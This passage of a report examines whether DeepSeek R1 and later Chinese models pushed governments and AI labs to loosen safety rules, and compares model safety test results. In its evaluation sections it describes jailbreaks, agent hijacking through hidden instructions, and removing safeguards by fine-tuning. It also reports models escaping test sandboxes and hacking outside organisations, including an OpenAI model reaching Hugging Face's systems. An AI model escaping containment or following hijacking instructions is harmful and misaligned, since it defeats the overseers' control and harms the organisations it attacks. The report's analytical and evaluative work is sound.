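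The increase is strong evidence against the fear that caused the sell-off. Taboga found no later drop in demand for AI chips, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can lead people to use more of it in total. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* noted that by October 2025, OpenAI had announced building plans with Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and Oracle.

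### Governments and the case for looser rules

The American government began turning away from AI safety rules before most officials had heard of R1, though the model gave it a new argument for doing so. On 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal the order. On 23 January, Trump ordered officials to write an AI action plan within 180 days. On 27 January, as the markets fell, he described R1 as positive and "a wakeup call for our industries", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025).

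On 10 and 11 February, governments and companies met in Paris for the third international AI summit. The first, in Britain in 2023, had concentrated on safety. Long before R1 was released, France had planned a broader agenda, with more attention to investment and public benefits. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He argued for light regulation mostly on the grounds of growth, jobs and the burden on small companies, and he criticised European rules at length. He also warned against buying cheap technology from "authoritarian regimes", which listeners took to mean China, but he did not present it as a reason to test American products less.

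The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while China signed it. Britain said the text was too vague about global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France and compared it with Stargate, an American project, rather than with DeepSeek.

On 14 February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyber attacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test frontier models. Ministers didn't give China as the reason for the change, and the government had published a plan to use AI for economic growth on 13 January, a week before R1's release.

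American companies and legislators made the connection with China more directly. In March, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the action plan. It presented DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead was shrinking and asked for federal protection from state AI laws, arguing that these would help China by burdening American developers. In May, Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing that the way to beat China was to innovate faster rather than adopt European-style regulation. The House of Representatives then voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, even though the argument about China was common in Washington.

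Amodei accepted part of this argument. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, he agreed that China could overtake the United States if American laws slowed American companies down. But he proposed limiting China's supply of chips so that the United States could be careful without being overtaken.

The administration published the plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July. It describes AI as a race for global dominance and tells agencies to remove rules that hinder development. It also recommends steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. The passage on red tape quotes Vance's Paris speech, and most references to China come later, in the parts on exports and diplomacy. The plan encourages American open-weight models partly for their strategic value, and Altman gave a similar reason for gpt-oss two weeks later. The plan also calls for research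 on how to understand and control AI systems, and for CAISI to test both American and Chinese models for security risks.

Some governments responded to R1 by tightening rules on Chinese products and on China's access to chips. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app within days, and Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices. Amodei had urged the United States to ban sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It restricted them in April 2025 but reversed the decision in July. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) had warned in January that such controls might speed China up by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently.

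China's government responded with encouragement. President Xi Jinping met technology executives, including DeepSeek's founder, on 17 February. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder told Xi that earlier worries about China's shortage of advanced chip-making had eased. If R1 intensified the race, it may have done so partly by raising Chinese confidence.

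### Reasoning models and American rivals

The arrival of reasoning models would explain much of what happened in early 2025 even if R1 had never been released. Google and DeepSeek had followed OpenAI with their own versions by the end of 2024. Anyone who accepted Amodei's account would have expected the cluster of reasoning models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released between January and April.

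DeepSeek may have influenced other developers before it released the finished R1 on 20 January. OpenAI previewed o3 a month after DeepSeek put its R1 preview online, so a comparison that starts with the finished R1 would miss any effect the preview had on o3. But o3 also fits OpenAI's own sequence of releases, and Google had released an experimental reasoning model the day before OpenAI announced o3.

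Competition among American labs explains the timing of some later releases better than R1 does. Within ten days in February, xAI released Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed on 25 March and took first place in a widely watched ranking based on users' votes. Ten days later, Altman announced that OpenAI would release o3 separately after all. He said that combining everything in GPT-5 had proved difficult and that OpenAI wanted to be sure it had enough computing power. Google's release, which was far more recent than DeepSeek's, may also have mattered.

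Altman still treated DeepSeek as a serious competitor. In the January session on Reddit, he predicted that OpenAI would have "less of a lead than we did in previous years", as Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* reported. A company can respond to this pressure through its prices, free products and open models even if it cannot finish its most advanced model any sooner.

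The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is a second case. Taboga found that Nvidia's shares fell only 4.6%, far less than those of Kimi's Chinese rivals, such as Z.ai. American companies again released new products soon afterwards, which Taboga describes as a response. But record-setting reasoning models had been appearing on Epoch AI's list every seven or eight weeks, so a new American model was likely within a month or two after almost any date.

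## Company records: whether leading labs loosened their safety rules and testing

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all rewritten their safety frameworks since 2023 to give more weight to what their competitors do. In some cases, the frameworks now allow a company to weaken its safeguards if a rival is careless. These changes are good evidence that competition affects safety rules, but weaker evidence that foreign competition does, because the companies rarely say which competitors they mean. In 2025, some labs tested models more quickly or published safety reports late, but they also introduced stronger safeguards, and in 2026 they restricted access to some of their most capable models.

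### The argument for matching a careless rival

The frameworks use the idea of marginal risk, the harm people could do with one more model that they couldn't do already. Suppose a Chinese developer published the weights of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. An attacker could download the model and remove its safeguards, so OpenAI would prevent little harm by refusing to answer the same questions. OpenAI would still pay for its filters and annoy biologists whose legitimate questions they blocked.

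This argument holds only if the two models are equally useful to an attacker. If OpenAI's model is more capable or easier to use, weaker safeguards would add to the danger. Once a second lab has relaxed its safeguards, a third can also make the same argument more easily, because attackers already have two poorly protected models to choose from.

### OpenAI's rule on rivals

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to release only models that it rated as medium risk or lower after adding safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, the day before the company released o3, replaced those ratings. Before release, a model with "High" capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. By the framework's definition, harm is severe if it kills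 or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

A new section covers rivals. If another frontier developer builds or releases a system with High capability, or the more dangerous "Critical" level, without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust what it requires of itself in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and it must then meet three conditions:

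- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition sets a low minimum. If OpenAI blocked 95% of dangerous requests and the rival blocked 20%, OpenAI could meet it by blocking 25%. Only the first condition could prevent such a large cut, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

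The public acknowledgement is the easiest condition for outsiders to check. OpenAI does not appear to have made one, so it has probably never used the clause. But rivals can also affect its decisions less visibly, because its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it reviews the safeguards for any High-capability model. OpenAI has not committed to disclosing how much this affected a decision.

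OpenAI's rule applies to rivals from any country. An open-weight developer would trigger it most easily, because it can't filter requests to a model that people run on their own computers. But it would first have to reach the same dangerous capability, and Chinese developers have usually done so months after American ones. During those months, OpenAI could not use their models as a reason to relax its safeguards. A rival that was less far behind would shorten that period, so foreign competition could lead directly to weaker safeguards under this rule, even if OpenAI has not yet used it.

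Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. It also noted that OpenAI no longer required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation. The reason OpenAI gave was unrelated to rivals: persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The same update added a requirement to write reports on how well its safeguards work.

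### Google DeepMind's changing wording

Google DeepMind's first safety framework (2024) made no allowance for rivals. The company said it would pause release or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing, if a model approached a dangerous level before safeguards were ready.

Google DeepMind published the second version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on 4 February. This version said only that the response "may involve" putting a model on hold, and it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Google's own adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". DeepSeek had released R1 15 days earlier, but a large company probably needs longer than that to draft and approve such a document, so R1 is unlikely to have caused this wording.

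Google removed the "may depend" sentence in the September 2025 version, but it also made rivals' models a factor in release decisions. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company considers what other public models can do and how strong their safeguards are. If similar models have few safeguards, Google reasons that "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". Google's protection against model theft can also count as adequate if it matches that of comparable models.

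Google DeepMind's April *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still contains both provisions. The comparison of deployment safeguards applies to models that people could misuse, for example in a cyber attack. Google leaves it out of the equivalent test for models that could automate AI research.

Unlike OpenAI, Google treats a rival's weak safeguards as an ordinary factor in its decisions and doesn't promise to announce when they have affected one. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to find out whether they have. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework's latest version, called it an improvement overall but found that it still relied on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

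### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic originally made the firmest promise. Anthropic (2023) committed to pause the development of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety standard they required. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, the company rejected the marginal risk argument, writing that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

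Under the one exception in its policy, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, if a "clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. This is much narrower than an exception for any foreign company that releases a good model with weak safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated the main promise in October. But in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), from May, Anthropic accepted the argument it had rejected in 2023. The company might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger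 and press the US government to regulate.

The footnote probably dates from October 2024, because Anthropic's lists of changes for its 2025 versions don't mention it. If so, Anthropic had qualified its promise three months before R1 was released.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic abandoned the unilateral promise altogether. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises, for example, to maintain its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse. For more dangerous capabilities, such as fully automated AI research, the policy sets out an industry standard that the company "cannot commit to following" alone.

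Anthropic described the reason as a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so by its own account it was preparing for a possible careless rival.

Anthropic's statements to the press sounded more immediate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quoted a company statement that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Neither statement named the competitors.

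The new policy contains three promises that depend on what rivals do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is about to have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
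| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. The first promise matches Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can be as careful as its lead allows. The other two would help safety practice spread, since a rival's better safeguards would give Anthropic a reason to improve its own. But the second requires every relevant competitor to be careful, so one careless developer anywhere in the world could stop it from applying.

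One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic had presented the old policy as unconditional. The critic argued that if Anthropic had always meant to keep its promise only while others made similar ones, it could have said so. The 2023 footnote strongly supports this criticism. The later footnote weakens it somewhat, since anyone who read the whole policy in 2025 could see that Anthropic might relax its safeguards because of a rival. However, Anthropic did not mention that possibility in the summary, where most readers would have looked for it.

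*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research group GovAI, was more sympathetic. It argued that honesty was better than leaving in place a commitment Anthropic would not honour, but warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* clarifies that the company can still choose to pause, and says it would "strongly consider pausing" even in situations that the three promises don't cover. This can't replace the old commitment because it leaves the decision to Anthropic. Amodei's call for pacing two months later is consistent with Anthropic favouring a slowdown but not wanting to slow down alone.

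### Shorter testing

The Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Eight people familiar with the company's testing told the newspaper that the tests had become less thorough. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, but gave some testers of o3 less than a week. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

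OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days later, OpenAI wrote in its framework that reasoning models allowed it to release improvements more often, so it needed tests that could keep up. Every covered model would go through automated tests, while slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and expert attempts to misuse the model, would check whether the automated tests were reliable.

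Automation could explain part of the cut in testing time, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. It helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to write a test for, which may be why some of GPT-4's dangers took two months to find. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, gave the newspaper's account some independent support by saying it had tested o3 in a relatively short time. Comparing o3 with GPT-4 still exaggerates the general trend, because OpenAI had released several models between the two and could reuse much of its earlier work.

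The newspaper's sources blamed competition, and the rivals it named were Google, Meta and xAI, not DeepSeek. The report supports the idea that racing shortens tests, but it points to American companies as the cause.

Anthropic also began to test less often, for a different stated reason. Its first policy required new tests at least every three months, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) says in its public log of the policy that the longer interval would avoid "lower-quality, rushed" work. It also admits that one round of tests under the old rule was three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

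### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, describing its abilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. In 2025, three of the leading labs released important models without one:

| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Mid-April, with more detail later that month |
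| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August |

Google said its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, although anyone could use it. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so didn't need its own report. xAI missed its own May deadline for completing its safety framework, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company over Grok 4.

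When a company publishes its safety test report late, people are already using the model before customers and outside researchers can check the results. The company may still have run the tests. Google and xAI both said that they had tested their models before release, and a company under pressure may find a report easier to postpone than a test.

Deep research is the only model in the table with a plausible link to foreign competition, because OpenAI may have rushed its release after R1. But for the first three weeks, only subscribers paying $200 a month could use it. OpenAI published the report on the day it opened the tool to cheaper plans, so it may have been treating those three weeks as a limited trial.

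The incentives changed when California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model when they release it. According to GovAI, this law and others in New York and the European Union built on the companies' voluntary frameworks.

### Stronger safeguards and restricted releases

Labs also took precautions in 2025 that took money and time. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, it switched on its ASL-3 protections for the first time because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These protections include separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and tighter security against theft. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent, released in July, as having High biological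 capability and added safeguards, although it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

These measures show that four to six months after R1, two labs followed their rules when those rules required expensive work. They don't show that the labs had become more cautious about a given level of danger, because better models triggered the measures.

However, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic made one of the rules easier to meet. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model's weights against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic called the change a minor revision and did not mention competitors.

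In 2026, some labs limited who could use their models. In February, OpenAI began giving vetted customers fuller access to its models' cyber capabilities. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but offered it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the race claim, that a lab releases its best model as soon as it can. However, Anthropic may have given up less than it seems, because the model was expensive to run and the company could still sell its other models to everyone.

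Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release six weeks after dropping its commitment to pause. Its employees had begun using the model on the day the new policy took effect, but this timing does not show that the old policy would have delayed it. The company also published a report that month on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. Its policy did not strictly require the report, because Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the relevant threshold, but the company had promised to write such reports as that judgement became harder to make.

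### American or foreign competitors

The rules themselves give little help in separating foreign competition from domestic:

| Framework | Which rivals count | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state | Its case for loosening the rules, as far as possible |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Any developer at the frontier | The overall level of risk, including from its own models |
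| OpenAI, April 2025 | Any frontier developer | That it has changed its safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, since September 2025 | The developer of any comparable public model | Nothing specific about rivals |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Any relevant competitor | An analysis of competitors, if high risk across the industry is part of its case for going ahead |

Only the first of these refers specifically to states, and Anthropic wrote it before any Chinese developer was close to the frontier. As a remedy, the May 2025 policy proposed asking the US government for regulation. Regulation could directly restrain an American rival but would have less effect on a Chinese one, which suggests that Anthropic was thinking at least partly about domestic competition.

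The companies' stated reasons also call for some caution. Blaming competition is less embarrassing than admitting that a safeguard was too expensive or that the company could not build it in time, and it supports Anthropic's argument for regulating all developers. The companies have published no internal messages showing which rivals they had in mind.

Even so, the current rules could make a trailing foreign developer matter more in future. Anthropic's first promise on rivals requires it to delay a highly capable model only while it has a significant lead over every competitor. If a Chinese developer were about to build such a model, that promise would no longer require Anthropic to delay, even if every other American lab were far behind.

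## Tests of released models: whether followers' models are less safe

In most published tests, Chinese models comply with harmful requests more often than the leading American ones. The difference was very large for DeepSeek's models in 2025 and smaller, on some tests, for the best Chinese models of 2026. But nearly all the Chinese models tested have open weights, while most of the American ones are closed, so the difference may come from how the models are released rather than which country they come from.

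Testers usually send a model harmful requests and count how often it complies. They repeat the requests with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around its safeguards. They also test whether an outsider can hijack an AI agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email that the agent reads while working for someone else.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek

CAISI published the best-known comparison on 30 September 2025. It tested DeepSeek's R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1 against four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results. (NIST is the agency that houses CAISI.)

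With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on frontier American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

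The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, openly took a side when he introduced the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The choice of American models also helped the American side, because it left out xAI's Grok, which had produced misinformation and hateful language, as Hansen points out in *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. According to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, so the test left out the filter DeepSeek uses on its own service.

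### DeepSeek's own tests

DeepSeek measured how much difference that filter makes and reported the results in the supplement to its 2025 *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The filter sends any conversation that contains words on a list to DeepSeek's V3 model, which checks the conversation against a set of rules. The system then decides whether to withdraw the answer.

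DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. They then combined the questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels matched those of human judges on more than 95% of a sample.

| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
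|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11% | 26% | 22% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9% | 12% | 80% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22% | 30% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14% | 30% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3 alone | 18% | 36% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V3 with filter | 5% | 2% | 47% |
| DeepSeek R1 alone | 25% | 86% | 2% |
| DeepSeek R1 with filter | 9% | 4% | 87% |

DeepSeek's 86% for R1 alone is close to CAISI's 94% for the later version. The two tests used different questions and jailbreaks, but DeepSeek had good reason to want a lower number, so its result makes CAISI's more believable.

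With the filter, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers than any of the American models, mainly because it refused almost everything. It was safer on jailbreaks than on plain questions, probably because jailbreaks contain more of the words on the filter's list. DeepSeek tested it with ready-made jailbreaks, so an attacker who adapted to the filter might succeed more often.

V3 and R1 were trained from the same base model, but with jailbreaks R1 gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as V3. The training that made R1 better at reasoning seems to have made it much easier to misuse. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also found a safety gap between R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and that R1's written reasoning was more dangerous than its final answers. In DeepSeek's results, too, R1 was safer with its reasoning hidden. Without the filter, it scored 35% for safety on HarmBench, a public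 set of harmful requests, and 58% when the reasoning was hidden. Some of R1's low safety scores therefore come from DeepSeek's decision to display reasoning that OpenAI mostly concealed.

DeepSeek took some of its comparison scores from the April 2025 version of an outside ranking, so at least part of this work came after R1's release.

### Concordia AI's monitoring

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, covers far more developers. It began publishing regular results with a report on the third quarter of 2025, which it summarises in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. It scores models from 15 developers on capability and safety, and calculates a separate risk index for cyber attacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

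OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models were consistently low-risk in all four areas. Scores for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, rose early in the year before the report and then fell for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier in biology, and Grok in loss of control.

Concordia AI also tried 31 ways of jailbreaking each model. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting them. Models from Google and xAI, which are also American, fell short along with the Chinese models, so the results did not divide by country. Concordia AI is Chinese and has no obvious reason to rank two American companies first, which makes this result more credible.

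Weak safeguards were also common. On one test of harmful biology questions, only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

According to the headlines of later updates in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving in May 2026 but safety against loss of control had stalled, and by August the risk indices had risen severalfold. Concordia AI launched a second version of its monitoring platform in July, so a change of method may account for some of that rise.

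### Newer models

CAISI's July 2026 test of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 gave much better results than its test of DeepSeek, at least in some areas.

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose | Refused most, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
| 10 long tasks in developing software attacks | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than American models and less often than other Chinese models |
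| Hijacking with the best of 31 publicly known attacks | No attack succeeded |
| Hijacking with attacks tailored to the model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones |

The first two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. The 30 requests included an explicit harmful aim, while the long tasks involved work that security researchers also do. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with an attack when the user doesn't mention a malicious purpose.

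CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers encounter, but tested GLM-5.2 without a filter. The GLM-5.2 results fairly reflect what someone who downloads the model would get, but the difference in filters makes the test an unfair comparison of how well Z.ai and OpenAI trained their models to refuse. CAISI also warns that Z.ai's own hosted service might give different results.

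Moonshot's Kimi K3 did worse. In their joint test that month, UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it helped without resistance. The test can't show how much safer the American models were, because the institutes were measuring capability and had switched off the American companies' filters. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the institutes ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted.

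Kimi K3 also escaped from a sandbox, a sealed computing environment for testing, that the British institute had built. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* attributes this finding to Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity company. The American record on this kind of failure is no better than the Chinese one. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had escaped from test environments in the preceding weeks and, unlike Kimi K3, went on to hack outside organisations.

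### Separating nationality from openness

These results can be arranged in a table by the developer's nationality and the model's openness. Each percentage is the share of harmful requests that a model complied with or answered unsafely when testers used jailbreaks. CAISI's percentages aren't directly comparable with DeepSeek's.

| | Open weights | Closed, or used through the developer's service |
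|---|---|---|
| **Chinese** | NIST: R1-0528 94%. DeepSeek: R1 86%, V3 36%, Qwen2.5 30% | DeepSeek: R1 with filter 4%, V3 with filter 2%. Little independent data |
| **Not Chinese** | gpt-oss: only part of CAISI's 8% for American models. Mistral: a company grade only. Llama: not in CAISI's or DeepSeek's tests | NIST: 8% for the American models together. DeepSeek: o1 12%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26%, GPT-4o 30%. Grok: rising loss-of-control risk, according to Concordia AI |

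Only two of the four cells have much data, and they are diagonally opposite. Comparing them changes nationality and openness at the same time.

The cleanest comparison is therefore between R1 with and without its filter, because the model and its country of origin stay the same. The filter reduced unsafe answers from 86% to 4%. This drop is larger than any difference between countries in DeepSeek's results. A developer can guarantee such a filter only on a service it runs itself.

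A test of the effect of nationality would compare gpt-oss, Llama and Mistral's models with Chinese open-weight models, with no filter on any of them. CAISI tested gpt-oss, but its summary gives only one figure, 8%, for all the American models. If that is a simple average of four models including gpt-oss, then gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, and only if the other three refused every one. That would be far below R1-0528's 94%, so openness alone probably doesn't explain DeepSeek's result, and DeepSeek's training was probably part of the reason.

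Qwen2.5, a Chinese model with open weights, gave unsafe answers to jailbreaks as often as GPT-4o did, so being Chinese also doesn't explain why some models are less safe. Concordia AI found that open and closed models had similar safety scores overall, but open models did notably worse in biology.

Company ratings are weaker evidence about the safety of Mistral's models and Grok. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave an F to xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French). The grades also cover governance and transparency, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they don't certify how safely any model performs. Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

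### How open weights change the risk

Once someone downloads an open-weight model, the developer's filters and account monitoring no longer apply. Only the training to refuse remains, and the user can undo that too. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 using prompts alone, so it treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easily people can misuse the model.

A determined attacker can alter an open model to remove its refusals, so whether it originally refuses 6% or 90% of harmful requests matters much less than how capable it is. Refusals still affect casual users, who won't take the trouble to alter a model, and customers of companies that host the original version.

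People who run agents have no reason to remove resistance to hijacking, because they want an agent to ignore instructions hidden in an email. GLM-5.2's improved resistance should therefore last after its weights are public, and it is some of the best evidence that a follower's safety work can benefit the people who use its models.

Developers cannot recall published weights. A developer that learns of a new danger can only publish a corrected version, and anyone can keep the old one. The developer of a closed model can change the filters the same day or withdraw the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, recommends several levels of access, with developers opening a model only when they have credible evidence that they can manage its risks.

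Closed models are not secure either. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If each attempt were equally likely to succeed, its chance of success would be only about 7%, so a safeguard that looks strong in a single trial can fail against a persistent attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, although safeguards were improving (*Frontier AI Trends Report*).

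Some closed models share the main weakness of open ones, which is that further training can remove their safeguards. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have let customers fine-tune certain models, that is, train them further on the customers' own data. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that the safeguards of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku were as easy to remove this way as R1's. But the companies can inspect what customers submit and stop offering fine-tuning, while DeepSeek can't do either for copies of R1 on other people's computers.

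### The case for open models

Defenders of open weights argue that outsiders can study these models and repair them. A security researcher can examine an open model without its developer's permission, and a company can add protections that suit its own use. Mistral told Axios that its customers add such protections, and that it is also risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

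In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall describes an incident in the summer of 2026 that supports the argument. An experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Refusals that would count in a model's favour in a safety test had hindered the victim of an attack. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who work on defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

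DeepSeek's filter is a repair that others can copy. The paper includes the full instructions for it and advises anyone who offers R1 as a service to build something similar. A host that did so might get most of the protection shown in DeepSeek's table.

However, a repair only makes the copies of a model that include it safer. If a bank adds a filter to R1, its customers are safer, but a criminal can still run R1 without the filter. This matters more as models become better at dangerous tasks, because the worst harms come from people who would never install a repair, while the benefits of openness depend on responsible users.

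Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked Hall what the alternative was. He argued that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep similar abilities from malicious people elsewhere. This is the marginal risk argument again, and it applies only to abilities that open models already have.

### From harmful answers to real harm

An answer that a test counts as unsafe often poses little real danger. DeepSeek found that R1 did badly on HarmBench largely because it failed to refuse questions about intellectual property, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct, so a confident but useless set of instructions would count as a failure of the safeguards.

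A model's capability can matter more than how often it refuses. A weak model that answers every question about computer attacks may help an attacker less than a strong model that answers one in twenty. DeepSeek's 2025 models had poor safeguards, but their cyber skills were well below the American frontier, which limited the damage they could do. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are much more capable, so the same lack of safeguards is more serious in them.

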